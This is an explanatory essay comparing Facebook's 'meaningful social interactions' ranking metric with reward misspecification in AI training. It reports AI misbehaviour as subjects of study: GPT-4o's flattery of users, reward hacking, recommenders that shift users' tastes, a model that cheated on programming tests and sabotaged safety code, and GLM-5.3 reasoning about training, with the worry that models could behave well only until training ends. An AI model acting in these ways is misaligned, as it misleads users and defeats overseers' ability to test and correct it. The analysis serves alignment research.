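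The investigators then found that the words clustered among users who had chosen the chatbot's "Nerdy" personality. That setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI had trained the personality with a reward meant to encourage playful language. When the investigators compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words, this reward scored the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The reward was a proxy for a playful style, and its designers didn't know that it also gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins.

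The habit also spread to conversations without the Nerdy setting, although OpenAI had applied the reward only within it. OpenAI attributes this to reusing some of the model's answers as training examples for later models, which made the habit part of the general training data. MSI also affected people it was not applied to, since users in the holdout group still saw what publishers and political parties wrote to suit it.

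OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and employees immediately noticed it mentioning goblins. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, telling the model to avoid them.

The case is useful because it is harmless, so OpenAI had nothing to gain from goblins and could describe the error in detail. It also shows how long a small bias can go unexplained, even when it appears as a rare word that anyone can search for. A reward that made a model slightly too agreeable would be harder to notice, because there would be no such word to count.

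### The closest match

| Case | Proxy | Source of optimization pressure | Independent check | Time to detection | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSI | Points for comments, reshares and reactions | Ranking software, product teams, publishers | User surveys and holdout groups | Six to ten months | New weights, filters and survey predictions over several years |
| Boat race | Game score | Reinforcement learning | Watching the boat | Immediate for anyone watching | Human demonstrations or ratings (proposed) |
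| Reward models | Predicted preferences | Best-of-n and reinforcement learning | Gold model | Immediate, by design | Stopping early, more data, larger reward models |
| GPT-4o update | Thumbs-up ratings, alongside other rewards | Reinforcement learning, then selection by user tests | Expert testers, then public complaints | Days for the April version, longer for milder ones | Return to an earlier model, new tests |
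| Audience-trained models | Choices of simulated readers | Training on winning messages | Second model comparing messages with sources | Immediate, by design | None tested beyond instructions to be truthful |
| Goblins | Score for playful style | Reinforcement learning and reuse of answers | Complaints and word counts | About four months to find the cause | Reward removed, data filtered, instruction added |

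The GPT-4o update is the closest match to MSI. In both cases, the company said it was serving users' interests and used their quick responses as a proxy, though those responses could easily differ from what was good for them. A user may give ChatGPT a thumbs-up for praising a bad business idea, or comment on a quarrel on Facebook and later regret it. The boat race and the goblin case did not involve user approval.

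The tests also failed in the same way. OpenAI trained the model partly on users' approval, then tested it by measuring whether users approved and came back. Flattery raised both the training reward and the test result, so the test could not expose it. Facebook's launch tests had the same flaw because they counted MSI. Both companies also had evidence from employees with doubts. OpenAI gave more weight to favorable user tests than to its testers' doubts, and Facebook would not go ahead with a proposal to curb long chains of reshares if it materially reduced MSI.

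The GPT-4o update seems a closer parallel to MSI than the audience-trained models are. Much of the concern about MSI was that publishers wrote worse posts to suit it, and both AI cases include a similar effect. In the GPT-4o update, the model wrote the replies and training favored the ones that people liked, so a single system did what publishers and a ranking formula did on Facebook. The audience experiment has no counterpart to the launch decision, in which staff saw good numbers, heard doubts and relied on the numbers.

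The two cases match less closely in how much weight the proxy carried. Thumbs-up ratings were one signal among several, and OpenAI added them to a process that already rewarded accuracy and safety, while MSI was the main goal that Zuckerberg gave his product teams. This difference doesn't settle whether either company was also pursuing its own interests, or whether it matters that GPT-4o learned its habits while Facebook's staff set the point values.

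The difference in speed has a simpler explanation. Anyone could see the flattery in a single reply and post a screenshot, and other people could ask the same question and get much the same answer. Each Facebook user saw a different feed, and an argument in it looked like the fault of the people arguing. The change was also easier for OpenAI to reverse, because restoring an older model took about a day and ended that version's flattery. Facebook could have restored its old weights almost as quickly, but a publisher that had hired people to write angrier headlines would not have changed back overnight.

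## Where the comparison weakens: the company's own motives

Calling MSI misspecified assumes that Facebook wanted its users to be better off. The leaked documents and later court records are consistent with two readings of the company's motives. In the first, Facebook wanted to improve users' wellbeing, as Zuckerberg said, and chose a bad proxy for it. In the second, Facebook wanted people to post and comment more, chose a good proxy for that, and gave wellbeing as its public reason. Only the first is a case of reward misspecification, because in the second the formula largely matched the company's goal.

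The results alone can't show whether a company chose a metric to benefit people or to benefit its business. Suppose two restaurant owners pay waiters a bonus for five-star reviews, one because she wants happy diners and the other because stars bring in customers. The waiters hand out free desserts in both restaurants, and both ratings rise. The owners start to behave differently only when a cook tells them that the bonus is making the service worse. The owner who cares about diners drops the bonus, while the other asks how many customers she would lose by dropping it. For Facebook too, the useful evidence is what the company did when interaction and wellbeing conflicted.

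### The hours Facebook gave up

Advertisers pay Facebook for its users' attention, so Zuckerberg was announcing a real cost when he forecast that people would spend less time there. The related video change reduced use by 50 million hours a day, or a minute and a half for each of two billion users. According to Metz, Mosseri told CNN at the time that Facebook was "slightly overvaluing how much time people spend on our platform".

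Some staff evidently believed in the goal of improving users' wellbeing. In a training video that Hagey and Horwitz describe, an employee spoke of the company's "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video. The survey of 69,000 people also suggests this, since a team that wanted only more comments would have had little need to ask which ones people found meaningful.

But the people who described the sacrifice also expected it to benefit the company. Zuckerberg wrote that the change would be "good for our community and our business over the long term too". The employee in the video gave a business reason alongside the ethical one: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them." Someone who thinks wellbeing and profit go together in the long run can sincerely promise to put wellbeing first without having decided what to do if they conflict.

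Facebook was also short of activity rather than viewing time. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they suspected that video and other professional content was part of the problem. If so, showing less video and more from friends would help the company as well as its users. Zuckerberg was giving up some viewing time to get more posts and comments, and a desire for more activity explains that almost as well as concern for users' wellbeing does.

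### What moved the formula afterwards

In a November 2019 note, Facebook staff called MSI "beneficial for most metrics" during 2018 and listed gains in daily users, revenue and time spent viewing News Feed. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell. These can both be true if people watched less video elsewhere on Facebook and read more of the feed. If the note is right about revenue, Facebook sacrificed less than Zuckerberg's announcement suggested.

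These gains fit either reading, because a feed that made people happier might also bring them back more often. The reasons staff gave for changing course are more informative. Early in 2019, the ranking staff decided that pursuing MSI had stopped bringing in more sessions and that ranking public content would work better. If they had seen MSI as a measure of wellbeing, they would have had no reason to drop it over sessions alone.

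Facebook had already made a similar choice in 2018, when it mixed more video into the feed in 11 countries. The note gives the loss of Android users in India as the reason, though a score built around friendship may also suit people badly where they use Facebook mainly for news, and they might have wanted more video. Facebook changed the formula in response to usage figures within months of the launch, but nobody has reported a comparable change in response to the 2018 survey that found no gain in wellbeing.

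### The April 2020 memo

The clearest conflict came in April 2020, when Anna Stepanov's team asked Zuckerberg to remove the boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook was already making the change for civic and health posts, and in a few countries such as Ethiopia and Myanmar. Stepanov wrote in her memo afterwards that "Mark doesn't think we could go broad", and Zuckerberg ruled out any launch that would materially reduce MSI.

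A defender of the wellbeing reading can point out that MSI was supposed to measure wellbeing. If Zuckerberg still believed it did, he was refusing to trade a large benefit to users for a smaller one. Reshares also do some good. In the 2020 election experiment, people who saw no reshares knew less about the news.

By then, the company had reasons to doubt the measure. An employee had written in November 2018 that the financial incentives Facebook's algorithms created did "not appear to be aligned with our mission", and political parties had complained in 2019. Court records also describe an email to Zuckerberg that year about "increasing scientific evidence" that Facebook harmed wellbeing, although the email concerned compulsive use, not the ranking formula. Someone who cared about wellbeing and had read all this might have asked for a direct test of wellbeing before treating a fall in MSI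 as a reason to stop.

If Stepanov reported him accurately, Zuckerberg was applying a limit rather than weighing one aim against another. Suppose he counted any fall in MSI of more than 1% as material. A repair that cut false content by 2% and MSI by 0.1% could go ahead, but one that cut MSI by 1.5% could not, even if it cut false content by 90%. With a weighted sum, a large enough cut in false content would outweigh the loss in MSI.

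In most of the repairs whose effects on engagement are public, Facebook did not give up engagement. Setting the angry reaction's weight to zero did not change activity, and Facebook weakened its "bad for the world" demotion until sessions stopped falling. A 2021 change is harder to fit with this pattern, because Facebook gave up engagement on purpose when it stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts. That change came nearly a year and a half after Stepanov's briefing, following user surveys and criticism over the attack on the US Capitol.

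### Goals in the court records

Newer evidence comes from lawsuits over young people's use of Facebook and Instagram. School districts and state attorneys general sued Meta in federal court in California, and their lawyers obtained internal documents and questioned executives under oath. In *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), the districts' lawyers list goals for time spent, including these:

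| Period | Goal |
|---|---|
| First half of 2014 | Grow time spent by 5%, including on Instagram |
| 2016 | Increase time spent by 12% |
| First half of 2019 | Facebook time per daily user "ahead of H1 goal" |
| 2023 to 2026 | Raise Instagram use from 40 to 46 minutes a day per user |

The 2019 entry is the most relevant to MSI. Little more than a year after Zuckerberg predicted that time on Facebook would fall, the company had a goal for time per user and was beating it. Instagram's goals covered both time per user and the number of daily users, which was meant to grow from 1.5 billion to 1.95 billion. Together, the two increases would raise total use from 60 billion to about 90 billion minutes a day.

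Joshua Simons, a former Facebook research scientist, testified that bonuses went to teams that "significantly boosted engagement". If so, employees' pay reflected the same priority as the limit Zuckerberg placed on Stepanov's proposal.

Lawyers trying to win a case selected these extracts, and most of them concern Instagram or teenagers. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers nevertheless described the business in similar terms in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). She wrote that Meta must maintain or increase users and engagement to maintain its revenue, and cited testimony that "the whole News Feed system is aimed at engagement". But a judge deciding a summary judgment motion has to view the evidence in the light most favorable to the side opposing it, and she left the disputed facts to a jury.

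The jury in the states' case against Meta never ruled on the company's motives, because Meta settled about a week after the trial began. In August 2026 it agreed to pay 47 states $17 billion, about a month of its 2025 revenue (Ortutay, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). Before the settlement, Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company consistently put profits ahead of safety, and that if people step away from the product "they are not going to make any money".

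Meta disputes this picture. Claims Journal's *Meta Loses Bid to Dismiss States’ Claims That Facebook, Instagram Addict Children* (2026) quotes a company statement that the evidence would show its "longstanding commitment to supporting young people". In a separate trial in February 2026, when a lawyer for a young user asked Zuckerberg about the Instagram milestones, he said he was "not trying to maximize time spent in a given month", according to Quartz, and strongly disagreed that he had misled Congress about time goals. KQ2 reports him saying that Meta used to have such goals for Instagram but now focuses on "utility and value". At a trial in New Mexico, which Lee (2026) covered in *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*, he also denied that the apps were addictive.

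Zuckerberg has called time spent a "proxy" for whether users find the platform valuable, the Daily Journal reports. This is partly right, since people tend to return to things they like. But in January 2018 he had argued that people could spend less time on Facebook and get more out of it, so the proxy can fail. More time also brings in more advertising money, so you can't tell from a goal for time spent whether an executive is thinking of value to users or of revenue.

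### Many aims, one number

Both readings assume that Facebook had a single set of aims. A third possibility, the compromise reading, is that many people with different aims agreed on the same metric. A researcher could support MSI because comments from friends seemed to help people, and a product manager could support it because comments kept people posting. The stated purpose also varied with the audience. Brad Parscale, who ran digital strategy for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, told Hagey and Horwitz that Facebook executives described the change to Republican leaders in June 2018 as a way to counter misinformation.

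People with different aims can agree on a metric as long as nobody has to choose between those aims. What "the company" wanted becomes clear only when whoever has the authority makes that choice. This explains how employees could speak sincerely of an ethical duty in 2018 and Zuckerberg could still protect MSI in 2020.

Economists and legal scholars have studied a similar situation in contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's reward function to a contract between an employer and a worker. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, meaning they don't specify what to do in every situation. A waiter's contract won't forbid bribing diners with desserts, but most waiters know not to because law, custom and common sense fill the gaps. An AI system that has only its reward function can't fill gaps this way, so the paper proposes building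 systems that can draw on these sources as people do.

A complete contract for a chatbot would need a correct reward for every possible pair of prompt and reply, which *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) treats as practically infeasible.

The MSI scale covered about half a dozen kinds of interaction and had no entry for insulting comments. The ranking software could not fill that gap, but Facebook's employees did when they warned that the formula was rewarding hostility.

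A gap in a contract may be an oversight, or it may suit one of the parties, a possibility that the usual account of misspecification leaves out. Economists call the power to decide whatever a contract leaves open "residual control", and at Facebook Zuckerberg held it. Users, whose wellbeing was the stated purpose, had no say over the points and could not enforce the promise. When Stepanov's team brought Zuckerberg a gap, he settled it in favor of the metric. How someone settles a gap is better evidence of what they want than the wording of the original agreement, so the memo is a better guide to his motives than the January 2018 announcement.

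### Aligned with whom?

If Facebook wanted activity and got it, one could object that the feed was aligned with its owner's goal, and that calling it misaligned only expresses disapproval of that goal. The objection has some force, because "misaligned" normally suggests that a system is doing something its developers would want to stop.

Whether the comparison holds depends on whose values count. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield define the alignment problem as a difference between the reward and what the relevant humans value, and they include the designer, users and other people the system affects. By that definition, a feed that pleased Facebook but left its users quarrelling would still be misaligned. Under a narrower definition that counts only the developer's intentions, it would be aligned. The choice matters in practice because a developer who has written down the wrong goal needs better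 measurement, but a developer whose goal hurts other people needs a reason to change it.

The feed did not fully serve Facebook's interests, either. The growth in sessions from MSI ended within about a year. One data scientist called the effects on politics and news "an increasing liability", and the November 2018 memo compared them to feeding users fast food, which "only works for so long". Activity this month is a proxy for the health of the business years later, so Facebook's objective was misspecified even if it was meant to raise activity. That failure was milder, though, because daily users and revenue did rise in 2018.

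Cooper and Arnao, of Georgetown University's Knight-Georgetown Institute, argue in a March 2025 article for ProMarket that market conditions lead platforms to settle on engagement. Users pay nothing, so a platform can't charge them more for a better feed, and it earns more by pleasing advertisers. People also find it hard to leave a network that their friends use. Platforms therefore have little reason to adopt designs that users would prefer on reflection, such as ranking by survey answers. Cooper and Arnao concede that TikTok, a strong new competitor, also built its feed around predicted engagement, but they answer that TikTok depends on advertising too. This suggests that more competition would not move platforms away from engagement without a change in how they earn money.

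AI developers need revenue too, so commercial motives don't set Facebook apart from them. In *AI and the Evolution of Social Media*, Schneier and Sanders (2024) predicted that companies would be "pressured to embed ads in conversations", where users would struggle to tell a recommendation from a paid placement. A 2025 *New York Times* investigation found a more direct incentive at OpenAI, where the flattering version of GPT-4o stood out in tests partly because users were more likely to come back daily.

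A chatbot company funded by subscriptions has somewhat different incentives from Facebook's. A subscriber on a flat monthly fee costs more to serve the more they chat, so the company gains from keeping subscribers but not from longer conversations. If the company sells advertising, each extra message is another chance to show an ad, and its incentives become much like Facebook's. With either source of revenue, the company can measure return visits within days but has to wait much longer to learn whether the product is good for people.

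### How much of the analogy survives

If Facebook adopted the metric to improve wellbeing, nearly all of the comparison with AI training holds. The company chose a proxy, kept optimizing it after it stopped tracking wellbeing, and was slow to check one against the other. The lesson for AI developers is to measure the target directly and keep doing so.

If Facebook's aim was activity rather than wellbeing, a formula that gives 30 points for a comment would still push arguments up the feed, and publishers would still adapt to it. But the problem would not have been a poor measure of wellbeing, and better surveys would not have helped users much if the company had no intention of acting on them. Pressure to change would have had to come from outside, through regulators, courts or competitors.

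The compromise reading fits the record best. The announcement, the survey work and the training video suggest that wellbeing was more than a cover story, but the 2019 and 2020 decisions suggest that it was not the overriding goal. Facebook behaved like a company that wanted its users to be better off as long as activity did not materially fall. An AI developer can end up in the same position by accepting every safety improvement that leaves usage alone and rejecting the rest. More accurate human feedback would help that developer find problems, but it would not lead the developer to launch a fix that reduced usage.

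## Where the comparison weakens: no objective was learned

Facebook's staff wrote their objective themselves, which sets MSI apart from AI training. An employee could read the points table and change a number, and the ranking software would use the new number the next time a user opened the site. Many AI researchers worry more about objectives that nobody writes down and that form while a system trains.

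Facebook's meaningful social interactions (MSI) metric was not a learned objective in either of two senses. One is a learned reward, a scoring rule that software derives from human judgments, like the reward models developers use to train chatbots. The other is a learned goal, which is whatever a trained system ends up pursuing and may differ from the reward its developers used.

### Learned rewards

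The MSI scale is a short list of point values, and anyone who reads it can see that a long comment earns as much as 30 likes. A reward model's scores instead depend on millions or billions of numbers that mean little individually, so people find out what it favors by testing it, as OpenAI's investigators did when they traced the goblins.

Facebook's staff could read the weights, but they still had to work out that 30 points for a comment would favor quarrels. The probabilities in the formula came from trained models, which are about as hard to interpret as a reward model. The written weights did make repairs quick and exact. When staff decided that reshares earned too many points, they could lower one number and know what they had changed.

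Facebook gave up some of this clarity when it began to rank posts by predicted survey answers. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan points out that the company never set out a theory of what is good for the world and left even that judgment to the users it surveyed. A model trained on their answers is a learned reward. If users tended to mark down posts written in an unfamiliar dialect, the model would learn to demote posts in that dialect, and this penalty would not appear in any table.

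### Learned goals

A system can have a goal in the relevant sense without wanting anything. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) counts a model's behaviour as consistent with a goal if the model performs the corresponding task well, whether or not anything inside it represents that goal. By this standard, the feed as a whole had the goal of getting comments, because engineers had programmed it to rank posts for that purpose.

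The trained part of the feed did not. It estimated how likely Juan was to comment on each post, and engineers trained it to be accurate. A standard way to score such a model is squared error. If Juan comments on political posts with probability q and the model predicts p, its average error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

This is smallest when p = q. If Juan comments on 3% of political posts, the best prediction is 3%, and a model that exaggerated his interest would score worse.

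Even a perfect prediction leaves an average error of q(1 − q), which is about 0.03 for Juan. If he began commenting on 30% of political posts, the error would rise to 0.21. If he stopped commenting, it would fall to zero. A model scored only on accuracy would do best with silent users, so the preference for comments must have come from the 30 points.

### Where the optimizing happened

The sorting step optimized fastest. It ranked about 500 candidate posts by score, much as best-of-n sampling picks the highest-scoring of a chatbot's answers. Sorting doesn't train the software, and it can only choose among posts that people have already written.

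Product teams worked more slowly, keeping the changes that did well in launch tests and building on them. Narayanan notes that programs called contextual bandits can automate some of this work by running the tests and adjusting the system based on the results.

Publishers and political parties did what a trained system does in reinforcement learning. They tried posts, saw how far each one spread, and felt pressure to write more of what worked. Lerman cites research showing that ordinary users also adapt what they express toward the kind of content that gets high engagement. Together, these groups changed the supply of posts, which the sorting step could not do.

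People learn slowly from this kind of reward because it is noisy. On TikTok, according to a 2022 study that Narayanan cites, an account's most-viewed video is on average 64 times as popular as its median one. An editor who sees one angry headline take off can't tell whether anger or luck caused it, and may need dozens of posts to find out. An AI agent in a simulated environment can make thousands of attempts in a day, so if its reward has a loophole, it may find it within hours, whereas publishers took months.

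Editors understand what they are doing and can explain it. Peretti emailed Facebook to complain, and political parties told its researchers that harsh attacks worked. An agent circling a lagoon gives its developers no such explanation. But AI developers have a record of every attempt the system made in training, and they can search it for the moment when a bad habit began. Nobody kept a comparable record of why thousands of editors changed their headlines.

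The two cases also need different repairs. Facebook's software used the weights every time it built a feed, so a new weight took effect at once. Developers normally use a chatbot's reward only in training, so changing it afterwards doesn't affect a model already in use. They have to retrain or replace the model. That is why OpenAI could remove the reward for goblins and still find them in its next model.

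### Russell's claim that feeds change their users

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued that feed algorithms learned to change their users, which is much worse than learning to promote quarrels. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he considers software that maximizes clicks. It could show people what they already like, but it could also change people so that their clicks become easier to predict. Russell thought that people with extreme political views are more predictable, so the software would get more clicks by making users more extreme.

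For example, suppose Juan has broad interests and clicks on 10% of what he sees, because the software can't predict what will interest him on a given day. If six months of partisan posts turned him into a devoted partisan who clicked on 30% of them, the software would get three times as many clicks from him.

The argument applies only to software that can affect Juan's tastes, counts clicks he will make months from now, and can learn that the early posts caused the later clicks. Reinforcement learning over a long horizon (the stretch of future the software takes into account) can meet all three conditions, but a formula that scores each post by what Juan will do with that one post cannot.

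Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the role of the horizon with an imaginary user called Bob. Bob dislikes the first conspiracy post he sees, which costs the software 100 points. But the post turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he values each later one at 100 points. If showing him nothing earns zero, the totals are:

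| Number of posts the software counts | Total from showing conspiracies |
|---|---|
| 1 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 |
| 10 | 800 |

Software that looks three or more posts ahead will convert Bob, even though he would have objected beforehand. A short horizon is also dangerous. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces trust later, and software that looks only one step ahead will choose it every time. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

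MSI had a short horizon. Its downstream term covered interactions further along a chain of reshares, but not Juan's own later behavior. The formula therefore did not reward making Juan more argumentative, although it might have done so by accident.

Facebook's own testing could have brought a longer horizon back in. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this on a small scale in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. A program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes easier to predict in the next round. Programs trained in the ordinary way did not use this trick. The researchers then trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. This selection often produced programs that used the trick. In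 a simulated news service, the same kind of selection made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further.

Launch tests resemble that outer round. A user stays in the same test group for a week or two, so a version of the feed that made people more argumentative could collect more comments by the end and look like an improvement. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) raises this possibility for any company that keeps retraining and tuning on short-term metrics. Krueger and colleagues suggest moving programs between environments so that none benefits from changes it has caused. This worked in the small tests but failed in the simulated news service. A company could do the same by assigning users to a different version of the feed every day, but it would then miss harms that build up slowly.

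There is little evidence that feeds have done what Russell describes. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) trained recommenders on simulated users whose tastes could shift. Reinforcement learning earned more engagement than a short-sighted method (7.49 against 5.71) and moved users' tastes toward a single point. Judged by users' original tastes, its recommendations were worth almost nothing (−0.08 against 1.99). The short-sighted method moved tastes in the same direction, but less. Adding a penalty for moving tastes too far reduced engagement under reinforcement learning to 5.28 but raised the value by original tastes to 6.21.

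The simulation shows that the mechanism can work, but not that it has worked outside the simulation. The researchers, who included Russell, designed it so that manipulation would be rewarded. They wrote that the extent of such influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

Experiments that turned X's or Facebook's algorithm on or off found mixed effects on political attitudes, but none showed that users became easier to predict or that changing users improved the algorithm's performance.

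Facebook has used reinforcement learning, for example to decide which notifications to send. But the leaked accounts of the 2018 feed describe predictions multiplied by fixed weights. Sorting posts by predicted comments is enough to explain why quarrels rose, and it would have increased them even if nobody's opinions changed. It is also probably easier to get clicks from Juan by finding posts that suit his current tastes than by changing his tastes. Russell's argument is a good reason to monitor feeds that optimize over months, but it doesn't explain MSI well.

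Chatbot training fits the argument more closely. Developers usually ask people to judge an answer after reading it, so training can reward whatever persuades the judge, including flattery and withholding information. In a 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining a good outcome when people's preferences can change. Each one either risked rewarding unwanted influence or was so cautious that it often made doing nothing the best choice.

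### Wrong goals from a correct reward

A trained system can also pursue the wrong goal when its reward is exactly right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

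Moving right and getting the coin had earned the same reward throughout training, so the agent had no way to learn the difference. The researchers greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels.

Shah and colleagues describe a worse version. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it learned to do so by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and was penalised so often that it would have scored better by standing still. It could observe the penalties, but it had learned to follow its partner.

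Facebook's ranking software could not fail this way because it applied the written formula to every post. If a new kind of post had suddenly become common, the software might have predicted comments badly, but it would still have ranked posts by predicted comments.

This limits the advice to keep measuring the target. During CoinRun's training, graphs of the reward and of coins collected would have matched perfectly, so the developer would have seen no warning. A good test has to include situations in which the two could differ, and someone has to think of them. One remedy is to change how training chooses among situations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training for the highest average score with training to reduce the agent's worst shortfall from the best possible score. If the coin is out of place in one level in a thousand, an agent that ignores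 the coin barely lowers its average score but loses the whole reward on that level. Methods based on the shortfall were more robust in simple grid worlds, though they did not always find the best strategy.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that misspecification and wrong generalization can occur together. A chatbot could learn from a flawed reward and then generalize in ways that even that reward would not favor.

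In November 2025, Anthropic reported on a model that its researchers had let learn to cheat on programming tasks, for instance by making the tests pass without solving the problem. The model then also misbehaved in ways that the training had not rewarded, including sabotaging code meant for safety research. MSI has no equivalent, because a formula that gives comments too much weight does not develop other misbehavior, such as interfering with the survey team.

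### Models that reason about their training

Some models now reason about the training process. Højmark and Newman (2026) found that GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, occasionally wrote, unprompted, about how its actions might affect later training, though the test scenarios did not mention training or future models. For example, it reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published the paper, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, in October 2026.

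In these cases, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it took to be its developers' own. The researchers worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until training ended. Højmark and Newman suspect that the habit grew out of reinforcement learning, in which reasoning about how to earn reward can help a model earn it. OpenAI has described similar reasoning in its own models, some of it so elaborate that researchers could not easily tell whether a model believed it was in training. A model can also guess wrongly. For example, it may recognise a safety test and conclude that the test rewards obeying every instruction, when it actually rewards refusing dangerous ones.

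A model that can recognise a test may behave differently in use, so good test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave there. Facebook's launch tests never had this problem, because the ranking formula did not distinguish a test from a launch and treated users the same way in both. Publishers could reason about the formula, but they couldn't make it score their posts well in a test and differently afterwards.

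### Lessons for trained systems

The lessons that carry over from MSI concern the choice of objective. Selecting strongly on a poor proxy exposes its flaws, whether in a feed or a chatbot, and better prediction doesn't fix them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the same point about an AI system that plans with a biased reward. If the system gets better at predicting the results of its actions, it pursues the wrong goal more competently.

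Facebook's ways of inspecting and repairing its metric work less well for chatbots. Even if a chatbot's reward were a short written table, reading it would not reveal what the chatbot had learned, and lowering a weight in the table would not remove a habit the chatbot already had. Developers need to examine the trained system as well as the objective.

For both Facebook's metric and a trained system, the most useful check is to examine cases where the proxy and the target are most likely to diverge. But Facebook could have found those cases among posts already on the site, while the developer of a trained system may have to invent situations that have not happened yet.
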